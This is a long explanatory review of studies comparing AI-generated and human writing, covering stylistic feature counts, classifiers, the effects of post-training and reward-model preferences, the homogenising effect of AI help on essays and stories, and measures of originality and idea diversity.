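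Whether a gap between AI and human writing is large depends on how much human writers differ from one another. Suppose an AI's sentences are on average two words longer than people's. That is well within the human range if the average sentence length of two human passages typically differs by six words, but far outside it if the typical difference is half a word. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) applies this idea by dividing the difference in style between AI and human passages by a measure of how much two human passages differ. The paper also counts AI text that varies much less than human text as a failed imitation, even if its average is exactly right.

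Creativity researchers commonly do something similar when they report a gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviews tests in which people think of many different ideas. It found that models beat the average person by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations in most independent comparisons, but that the best people stay ahead in large samples. That range calls for caution because it runs from a modest lead to a very large one. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes the contradictory findings in this field to likely differences in method.

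### What else a study has to hold fixed

A fair measurement has to compare people and models doing the same task at the same length. The task matters because some assignments leave writers little room to differ. Garland expects human and AI text to be more alike in a 500-word summary of a set article, and expects most students to write less like the AI when they reflect on personal experience. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore compares frequencies one register at a time. A register is a kind of language suited to a situation, such as a news report or a conversation.

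Differences in length can distort a comparison between texts. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the AI texts averaged 466 tokens and the human texts 273. The AI texts contained 90% more different words, but longer texts nearly always contain more. On a measure of variety within a moving window of fixed size, which reduces the effect of length, the AI texts scored only 12% higher.

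*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) matches human and model stories by prompt. Thennal and Hatzel took human stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit forum where users write stories in reply to posted prompts, and gave the same prompts to the models. They used only pairs of human stories posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that the second writer was unlikely to have copied ideas from the first. They also required at least 100 upvotes, so their baseline is popular amateur fiction, not the forum's typical output. The stories date from 2014 to 2024, so the models may have seen some of them in training, and a few of the latest may not be wholly human.

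A researcher needs many outputs for each prompt, because one text can't show how often a model does something. If 100 people answer a prompt and the model answers it once, the researcher can measure how much the people vary but not how much the model does. Running the model once on each of 100 different prompts doesn't solve this, since the variety may come from the prompts. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), participants who judged the variety of a model's output differed widely in how many texts they needed, from a handful to hundreds. They also disagreed about what counted as variety. One participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and wondered whether the results were similar, because the plots differed but every story was about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido.

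A study also has to name the model, its version and its settings, because different models write differently. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models fell into distinct clusters, some closer to the human reviews than others. Newer versions aren't always better. In the ten-word test, GPT-4-turbo scored well below the older GPT-4. Prompts matter too, since GPT-4 did better when instructed to vary the words' etymology. Without these details, nobody can repeat a test or tell whether its result still applies to the models of late 2026.

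Judges should not know who wrote what, or their ratings will mix their opinion of the text with their opinion of AI. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. Its 556 participants chose which of two retellings of a short story better captured a given style. Some saw no labels, some true labels, and others false ones. Any difference between these groups comes from the labels, since the texts were the same. The researchers avoided asking the unlabelled group about their use of AI tools, because the question might have made them suspicious.

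Researchers should also choose their measure of quality before they see the results, since reasonable measures can disagree. Thennal and Hatzel cite two earlier studies that measured originality in similar ways, by looking for unusual sequences of words. One found that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than models, and that post-training lowered the models' scores. The other found that post-training raised models' originality above the human average. The studies also used different baselines, but a researcher who ran both measures could support either claim by choosing which result to publish.

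### Good texts in a monotonous collection

Even a blind test with a well-chosen baseline can miss repetition across texts if judges rate each text separately. For example, scoring software rated GPT-4's word lists higher than the average person's. About 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope", while the most common word in the human lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them. There is nothing wrong with "microscope" in any one list, but its frequency alone puts GPT-4's lists, as a collection, at a distance of at least 0.68 from the human lists.

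Thennal and Hatzel found a comparable pattern in stories. They showed judges one story and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story was human-written and the choice was between another person's story and a model's, human judges picked the model's 72.7% of the time, though this figure is based on only 11 sets of stories. The researchers then used GPT-5 to judge many more sets, including stories by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In the verdicts on these sets that it was most confident about, GPT-5 matched a human story with another human story just 6.8% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the human judges on 81% of the sets that both had judged, though a model may well judge similarity differently from people.

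A model's story can be closer to a person's story than another person's story is. If the human stories were towns scattered around the edge of a circular island with a radius of 10 kilometres, and the AI stories were a cluster of houses in the middle, the cluster would be 10 kilometres from every town, while two towns picked at random would be nearly 13 kilometres apart on average. The AI stories would then be closer to each human story than the human stories are to each other on average, even though the AI stories would all be in the same place.

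Rating stories one at a time misses this clustering, which can also occur when people write with AI help. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance improved individual stories but made them less varied as a group.

To measure both quality and diversity, judges have to see several texts together. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people read each set of five stories that one model wrote from one prompt, and gave the set one score for quality and another for diversity. The two scores may not be fully independent. One training method did worse on diversity with these readers than with the automatic measure, and the researchers suspect that people are reluctant to call a set of stories diverse when the stories are bad.

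## Comparing large collections of text: grammar and style

Researchers can measure how closely AI text resembles human writing by counting features of its style, a method called stylometry. Several large comparisons use a list that the linguist Douglas Biber drew up in the 1980s to describe how speech differs from writing. It has 67 features, mostly grammatical, which software can count in any English text. Some are typical of speech, such as contractions, first-person pronouns and fillers like "well" and "anyway", while others are typical of dense prose, such as long words and nouns made from verbs. Researchers turn the counts into rates, so a 1,500-word text with 12 contractions scores 8 per 1,000 words.

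### A matched comparison

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and models continued the same texts, so that both wrote the same sort of thing. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which were academic articles, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave each model the first passage, asked it for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had continuations from all six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Meta's Llama 3.

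GPT-4o departed from the human passages most clearly in features like these:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, slamming the door" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied surprised nobody" | 2.6 times |
| Noun made from a verb or adjective (nominalisation) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
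| Two phrases joined by "and" | "salt and vinegar" | 1.9 times |
| Passive that doesn't say who did it | "The window was broken" | about half |

GPT-4o wrote this sentence about a wrestling match: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It contains two participial clauses, and a sports reporter could easily have written it. The model's writing differs from a person's only in how often such clauses appear across thousands of passages.

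Reinhart and colleagues used the rates to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many small decision trees, to identify which of the seven sources each text came from. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its mistakes confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2% of the AI texts as human and 9.8% of the human texts as AI. Classifiers trained to distinguish human texts from those of a single model were typically right 93–98% of the time, even on a second collection of texts that they hadn't been trained on.

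The classifiers did much worse on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, an older model. Those trained on text from the tuned models still beat guessing, while those trained on text from the untuned Llama models scored exactly 50%. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) similarly concludes that each model departs from human style in its own way and that the departures vary by genre, so there is no single "AI language". The models it covers imitated English better than Czech.

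This kind of test still works on newer models, though simple classifiers are less accurate on some of them. Shan and colleagues built a style classifier that was right 91.7% of the time across eight openly downloadable models, 82.1% of the time for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini.

### How training narrows the style

Comparing the two forms of Llama 3 shows roughly when the difference appears. The base models have only been pre-trained, and the instruction-tuned models have also been post-trained. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base models used Biber's features at close to human rates, while the instruction-tuned models had much the same habits as GPT-4o. In both forms, the larger model's writing was no closer to human writing than the smaller one's.

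Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. It used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its continuations. The words that base models overused were mostly accidental. For example, Llama 3 8B overused "Deborah" largely because it wrote the name 308 times in one document. This suggests that a base model can match people's averages and still write poorly.

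*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* also places a base model, a version of Llama 3.1, closest to human style overall. Some texts from the tuned version of GPT-3.5 had nearly the same score on Biber's scale from chatty to informational prose.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which traits get high scores from the graders that developers use in post-training. It compared pairs of answers to the same question that differed mainly in one trait: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For example, one answer about the benefits of exercise mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon-filled version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four graders and three chatbots chose between the answers in each pair, and people judged 100 pairs for each trait.

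The models preferred the list 89.5% of the time and the wordier answer 60.1% of the time. Over all five traits, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges in 39.4% of cases, compared with about half for random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

Part of the cause lies in the ratings used to train the graders. In a sample of 2,500 rated pairs, when only one answer contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Training can turn a mild preference like this into a fixed habit. If raters prefer the version with a list in 65 cases out of 100, and the grader learns only that lists tend to win, the model earns the highest score by using a list every time, including the 35 cases where people would prefer a paragraph. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly describes how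 training greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers. It also warns that when developers penalise length, the training pressure can shift to other traits, most likely flattery and a confident tone.

Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test participial clauses or nominalisations, so the link between raters' preferences and the grammar in the table is an inference. Raters who mildly favour expert-sounding answers could well push a model towards dense, noun-heavy prose. But post-training also includes example answers for the model to imitate, and Reinhart and colleagues note that companies don't publish enough about the process to separate the causes.

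In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) suggest a different explanation, that developers increasingly train models on mathematics, code and reasoning, which reward packing information into few words. All nine of the recent models they tested used more rare word sequences than people do, and more inanimate subjects with verbs that suit living things, as in "the policy wants". Most also strung more nouns together, as in "customer complaint response team". When Clark and colleagues trained a model further with a penalty for length, its language became less like people's. Ratings that favour length can also make a model's prose less like people's.

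### Reading an axis

A random forest gives little idea of how it reaches a verdict. Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, used linear discriminant analysis, which is easier to inspect. They compared three groups of texts:

- 691 reports that students in an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University wrote in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots were common
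- 278 published articles by statisticians
- 4,908 passages of academic prose by GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5

The method gives each text a score by multiplying the rate of each feature by a weight and adding up the results. It chooses the weights that put the groups' average scores as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group. The line along which the scores fall is called an axis. Three groups need at most two axes because their three averages always lie on a flat plane.

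Here the first axis accounted for 95.6% of the variation and the second for 4.4%. These figures add up to 100% because they cover only the differences between the three groups, not the variety within each group. The first axis had the AI texts at one end and both students and experts towards the other. The second separated the experts from the students and the AI texts.

The software rescales each feature so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. On the first axis, first-person pronouns have a weight of −1.03, "there is" and similar phrases −0.69, and average word length +0.60. A report that is one standard deviation above average on the first two and one below on word length gets a score of −1.03 − 0.69 − 0.60 = −2.32 from these features, which moves it towards the human end. The opposite pattern would give +2.32.

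A feature can differ considerably between the groups and still have a small weight. Present participles are conspicuous in GPT-4o's prose but have a weight of only 0.13, probably because texts with many participles also have long words and many nominalisations. Once the classifier has counted those, the participles add little.

The classifier labeled 99.46% of 1,470 test texts correctly, making eight mistakes. About 84% of those texts were by AI, so a classifier that always answered "AI" would have scored 84%. A bigger problem is that the models were continuing journal articles, while the students were writing reports on subjects such as bike-sharing and New York housing. The AI passages were also much shorter, averaging about 530 tokens against roughly 1,800 for the student reports. The axis therefore mixes the difference between people and AI with differences of genre and length. The experts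 also wrote articles, and their texts were still on the human side of the axis, which suggests that genre isn't the whole explanation. The matched passages of Reinhart and colleagues are better evidence of the effect of AI alone.

### AI habits in people's own writing

Colando and colleagues used their measures mainly to see how students' writing had changed. In reports from 2024 and 2025, present participles had risen by 0.93 standard deviations and average word length by 0.89, while first-person pronouns had fallen by 0.28. The word "underscore" went from 0 uses in the earlier reports to 35 in the later ones, and "enhance" went from 14 to 122. The shift was largest at the beginning and end of the reports, where students introduce and discuss their work. The researchers think students were probably consulting chatbots, though they can't tell which students did.

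Scientists' prose has changed too. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. Nobody knows which of the later passages were written or edited with a chatbot, so they also ran an experiment in which they asked GPT-3.5 to improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers, using ten prompts based on what colleagues and students said they used. If a feature changes in the same direction in the papers and in the experiment, chatbots are a plausible cause.

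Several features passed this check. Words became longer, and more of them were ones people learn later in life. Adverbial clauses, commas and negations became more common, while conjunctions, compound words and brackets became rarer. Dates also became rarer because the model often deleted references to other papers. Across the real papers, "utilize" and "subsequently" became more common, while "use" and "then" became less common.

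Function words such as "the" and "of", the most useful clue to a paper's period, failed the check. They became more common in the later papers, but GPT-3.5's versions contained fewer of them. Other models may behave differently, since editing by the three models that Shan and colleagues tested raised the share of function words. A classifier using 24 features scored 0.65 at identifying the period of five-sentence passages, where 0.5 is guessing. A modest score would be expected if many of the later passages contained little AI wording.

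Studies disagree about whether AI makes vocabulary richer or poorer. Miletić and Falk found that vocabulary became less varied after GPT-3.5 edited a text, though not on every measure. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites work by Zamaraeva and colleagues in which people's news writing had more varied grammar than the models' but less varied vocabulary. Shan and colleagues also found more varied vocabulary in generated text than in human text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared two samples of 8 million tokens each and found 122,758 different words in the human sample and 46,260 in the AI sample. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the AI sample and 870 times in the human sample. Some of the gap between the samples probably comes from people's misspellings and from differences in subject, since Massaro picked the human texts at random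 instead of matching them to the AI texts. The studies' findings can all be true, because a model can avoid repeating a word within a page and still use the same words on every page.

### Making AI text sound like a person

If AI style comes largely from post-training, better prompts or further training might remove it. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues tried both with nine openly downloadable models in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025). The models wrote one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating a particular user each time. When the prompt only described the user, a classifier could tell the AI replies from human ones at least 85% of the time.

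Adding ten of the user's past replies to the prompt made the AI replies harder to spot, and so did adding related earlier posts. The researchers also had the models write 20 replies to each post and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human. With these methods, the main classifier's accuracy fell to 70–80%. Even at 70%, the total variation distance between the human and AI replies must be at least 0.4. Emotional tone was among the hardest features to correct, and the base models generally gave the most convincing replies.

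Replies that sounded more human were also further in meaning from the user's actual reply. The most human-sounding of the 20 candidates was also the closest in meaning in only 5–10% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance. Pagan and colleagues see a trade-off between sounding human and being faithful to the meaning. Its size is hard to judge because two people answering the same post often say different things, so a reply that differs from the user's may still be something a person would have said.

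Further training on users' posts made some models in this study harder to spot and others easier. *LLM style*, Reinhart's annotated reading list, describes a more successful attempt, in which Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained models further on tweets and greatly reduced the difference in Biber's features. A model's usual style can therefore be changed, though this may take a lot of the right kind of text.

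In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit AI drafts to sound like themselves. The texts were ones where personal style matters, such as wedding vows and apology letters. For each draft, participants supplied a few invented details to OpenAI's o4-mini, then edited what it wrote for at least two minutes. They also wrote some texts alone. Software then compared the style of the texts.

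Editing moved the drafts more towards each person's own style than towards other participants' styles, so people were doing more than making the text generally human. One changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another replaced "assistance" with "help". Even so, the edited texts remained closer in style to AI text, and to other people's edited texts, than to what their editors had written alone. On average, participants rated the edited texts as just as true to their style as the ones they had written themselves. When asked how they would like to write such things in future, 58 chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone, and 3 chose using the draft as it was.

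The software may have overstated the gap because it compared texts written for different tasks, and a person might write an apology in a different style from their wedding vows. The writers also didn't have to read their vows aloud, and they might have edited them more heavily for a real wedding.

### When a difference in style matters

The participants didn't notice the remaining AI style, but that doesn't settle whether it did any harm. Stylistic distance counts every departure from human habits equally, whether it makes a text better or worse. In the study by Colando and colleagues, students' reports became less like earlier students' writing but more like experts' writing.

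Readers sometimes prefer the altered version. Miletić and Falk showed 20 researchers in their field pairs of passages, each an original and GPT-3.5's revision of it. On average, the readers found the revised passages clearer, more exciting and slightly more authentic, with no significant difference in trustworthiness. Most of these effects were small, and many of the prompts had asked for clearer writing. The five readers interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing, although the group's ratings had favoured it overall.

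Clark and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that AI text has become harder to read. They counted constructions that earlier research links to reading difficulty, while Miletić and Falk asked readers directly. The studies also used different models and tasks. A model's usual style has less influence when it tidies a researcher's paragraph than when it writes a new text.

A change in style may also make no practical difference. *LLM style* summarises a study by Mak and Walasek (2025) of 4,820 reports by British psychology students. Words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in 2023 and 2024, and the prose became more complex, but grades stayed the same.

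Small changes can still add up when many people use the same tools. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite thousands of human texts. The rewritten texts varied 21–50% less in complexity, although 87% of them stayed very close to the original in meaning. Software that infers personal characteristics from writing was about six percentage points less accurate on the rewritten versions. That is a problem for psychologists who study people through their language, though someone who only wanted a clearer email might welcome it.

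## Comparing large collections of text: content and originality

Counts of participles and nominalisations describe a text's style, but two essays with identical counts can argue opposite things. To compare the meaning of thousands of texts, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes. Developers train the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

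### Meaning as a distance

The numbers place each text at a point, like map coordinates, and points that are far apart should differ in meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two points from the centre of the map. If each list had only two numbers, texts at (3, 4) and (4, 3) would both be 5 units from the centre, so their similarity would be (3×4 + 4×3) ÷ (5×5) = 0.96. Texts at (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0, which suggests they are unrelated.

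Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from lists of fitness ideas. Two people suggested eating fruit every day, in different words, and their ideas had a similarity score of 0.37. A model suggested a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Because people vary their wording more than a model does, embeddings can make AI text look more uniform in content than it is.

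### How AI help changes an essay

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They picked 45 at random to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model produce less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

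When GPT-4o sorted the essays by position, those that took neither side were 68.9% more common among heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them. On a map of the embeddings, the essays by people without AI were widely scattered, and the light users' essays were spread out in much the same way. The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster in an area with no human essays.

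Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants decided how much to use it. People without strong opinions about money might have been more likely to let the model write the essay, and also more likely to write a neutral essay without it. Comparing all 55 people in one group with all 45 in the other would have removed this problem, but the 68.9% figure covers only the heavy users.

Another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem by having people and models revise the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to fixing only its grammar. They drew an arrow on the embedding map from each first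 draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer, pointed roughly the same way and ended in an area that no student's essay had reached. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku least, and even the grammar-only instruction produced a noticeable shift.

Some of that movement probably comes from rewording, since the models replaced far more words than the students did. An essay can move across the map without its conclusion changing. The map also shows only two dimensions out of hundreds, so arrows that look parallel on it could diverge in the others.

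Individual edits are better evidence that meaning changed. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which the new reason contradicted. This edit might barely change the embedding, since most of the words are the same. Embeddings can therefore miss a reversed argument as well as exaggerate a change of style. The researchers chose their examples, so these don't show how often such reversals happen.

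Abdulhai and colleagues also examined about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Each paper had one review that the detector Pangram classed as human and one that it classed as AI-generated. The AI reviews' average score was 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The study's abstract describes this gap as a full point, which doesn't match those averages. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI reviews were 136% more likely to raise reproducibility. The quality of the papers can't explain these differences, because both kinds of review covered the same papers. But a reviewer who delegates the job may also have read the paper less carefully, so the model may not be the whole cause.

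### The choices that AI stories make

A fiction writer has to decide who drives the plot, what order to tell it in and how much to explain. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared those decisions in 10,272 human short stories from published books with those in versions by five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Another model inferred a writing prompt from each human story, and the five models wrote from that prompt.

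The researchers used questions drawn from the stories themselves, not chosen in advance. They had GPT-5.1 summarise 600 of the stories under headings such as character, plot and time, compare the six versions of each story, and propose multiple-choice questions that would distinguish the versions. After merging duplicates, they had 304 questions, such as how often the story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions for all roughly 61,000 stories. On a sample of 240 answers, it agreed with two human annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other.

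A classifier used 257 of the answers, leaving out those about style, to sort human stories from AI ones. It scored 93.2% on macro-F1, which averages how well a classifier identifies each group, penalising both misses and false alarms. Always answering "AI" would score about 45%, because five-sixths of the stories were by AI. Just 30 questions were enough to score 84.8%. The answers differed most clearly on points like these:

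| Feature of the story | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

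In a typical AI story, a frightened character has a tight chest and a cold sweat, whereas a human author is more likely to write that the character was afraid. The models appear to follow the common advice to "show, don't tell" for feelings but ignore it for themes. Individual models also had their own habits. GPT-5.4 used gossip to move the plot in 64% of its stories, and Gemini gave 88% of its stories a bleak, oppressive setting.

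The method isn't needed to detect AI text, since classifiers given the raw text scored above 99%, but the differences it finds are harder to edit away. When Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwrought prose, the classifier's score on them fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. The small drop also reduces the concern that Gemini 3 Flash, which read each story in full, recognised AI prose and let that influence its answers about plot.

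Length may explain some of the gaps in the table. Three of the models wrote stories of about 3,000 words, half the human average, which leaves less room for subplots. The classifier did equally well on stories of matched length, but the percentages in the table are not adjusted for length. Editors had also worked on the human stories, while the models wrote from one prompt without revising.

Russell and colleagues also measured how unusual each story's combination of choices was. Of the human stories, 24.7% were among the rarest tenth of the whole collection, compared with 7.1% of the AI stories. Some of this gap arises because the collection has five AI versions for each human story and all five models make similar choices, so an AI story has more stories similar to it. Measuring how widely each source's stories spread around their own average is fairer, and the human stories were 22% more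 spread out.

### Measuring the originality of one text

Other measures of originality compare a text's wording with a very large collection of earlier text. The simplest one counts how many of the text's word sequences, or n-grams, do not appear in the collection. For example, if the only sequence of five or more words from the ten-word sentence "The kettle sang like a drunk uncle at a wedding" found on the web is "drunk uncle at a wedding", then the other five words are not part of any match, and the sentence is 50% unique at a minimum length of five. At a minimum length of six, it is 100% unique. The same matching can reveal rare phrases that an AI-written book shares with existing books.

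*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) adds up these shares over a range of minimum lengths to get its Creativity Index. With lengths from five to eight, the kettle sentence would score 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5, and a ten-word cliché found whole on the web would score 0. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than models on this index on average. When only exact matches were counted, their lead was 52.2% in novels, 31.1% in poems and 115.3% in speeches. The models, which included GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT, are now very old.

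The index also depends on the collection it searches. GPT-4 had learned from text newer than the web collection, so any text it borrowed from those newer sources would have looked original. Lu and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's novels with text by other AI models, and people scored 30.3% higher than GPT-4. But that test favours people, because a human novelist can do well just by not writing like a chatbot. Results also depend on which human writing is chosen. *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, a bigger gap than the one between people and models in poetry. A related measure, in *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025), ranked two small models in the opposite order after the researchers swapped one set of human answers for another.

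New wording can also be bad. For *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers closely read fiction from the New Yorker and passages by openly available models. They judged whether each highlighted expression made sense, suited its context and seemed original, and the researchers counted it as creative only if it did all three. Unusual word sequences were more likely to be creative, but about 91% of the most unusual quarter did not count as creative. One of the rejected phrases was GPT-5's "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The human line "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" did count as creative, though its word sequences are fairly ordinary.

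In a small follow-up with five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1, the odds that an expression was creative were about half as high for each model as for the human writers. The human writers were again a very strong baseline, since few people can publish fiction in the New Yorker.

Ordinary readers, by contrast, rated AI and human stories about equally creative. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected blind ratings of 100 stories from Reddit and 100 by five recent models. On a five-point scale, the AI stories averaged 3.27 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Creativity Index barely correlated with these ratings (0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A language model asked to judge the same stories also failed to match the readers,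 giving every AI story full marks for creativity.

Psychologists also measure originality with divergent-thinking tests, which ask people for many different ideas. A well-known one asks for uses for an everyday object such as a brick, where a common answer like "doorstop" scores lower than an unusual one like "grind it up for paint". Models have scored higher than the average person on several such tests, including the ten-word test used by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues. Tutone and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that these tests measure creativity, even in people. The scoring can also miss repetition, as it did when GPT-4 kept putting "microscope" in its word lists.

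### One good story, many similar ones

Stories can also be good individually and monotonous as a group, as Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 among writers with an AI assistant.

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in plots. They gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a lost man asks a policeman the way to the station. Kafka's policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. GPT-4 wrote 100 endings, and none resembled Kafka's. The policeman said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

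To measure this, the researchers cut a story off at various points and had a model write 20 new continuations from each. GPT-4 then counted how many continuations contained an event like the one that came next in the original. The score is minus the natural logarithm of that share, averaged so that repeats count more when the model has seen less of the story. An event that recurs in half the continuations at every point scores 0.7, and one that recurs in a twentieth scores 3.0. Human stories scored significantly higher than stories by GPT-4 and Llama 3. Llama's plots also recurred in GPT-4's continuations almost as often as in Llama's own.

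The measure fits human judgment fairly well. GPT-4's judgments of whether two events matched correlated at 0.85 with those of four people, compared with 0.50 for embeddings. But because the continuations all come from models, a human story gets a high score simply for being unlike a model's. If half of Reddit's writers had the lost man arrested, that plot would still count as unique. The study by Thennal and Hatzel gives stronger evidence on this point because it compared people's stories with one another.

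In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times, using requests that people had sent to chatbots. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

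Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results and found them much weaker than they looked. Two answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 seem extraordinary. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Using the original study's answers, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 and that 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, so a river metaphor and a thief metaphor can count as the same answer. The original study's pairs still passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

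The re-examination also counted the metaphors directly. Of 750 answers by 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, while sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in 13% to 19%. Some answers used several metaphors. In the original study's data, 90.2% of answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% a weaver. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, but on that topic the models did all give much the same answer.

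People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, but neither study has a human baseline, so it is unknown whether people would do any better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors in a small pilot, but discarded the answers because they suspected that most of the paid participants had used AI.

Studies that include human text give mixed results. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with 800 AI essays on the same topics. The average distance in meaning between two essays was almost the same for people (0.825) and AI (0.824), but the average distance in style was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for AI. Most pairs were probably about different topics, though, which would hide any sameness within a topic. In research abstracts, human texts have even been found to be more uniform than AI texts.

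AI answers to a survey question can each cover more themes than human answers but be more alike as a group. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined answers to a question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical AI answer covered four themes and the typical human answer one, but the average similarity was 0.535 among AI answers and 0.347 among human answers. The AI answers were also longer, at 31 words compared with 12, which probably accounts for some of the extra themes. Requests for data to be deleted appeared nearly three times as often in the human answers, so a company relying on the AI answers would have misjudged what its customers wanted.

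### Whether better prompts or more users help

The simplest remedy would be to ask for something original. Lu and colleagues told ChatGPT to be bold and creative, but its Creativity Index hardly changed. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request on 15 models, and all five spread the answers over more dimensions of the embedding space. The best rewording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers that a language model could sort by idea, this rewording reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%.

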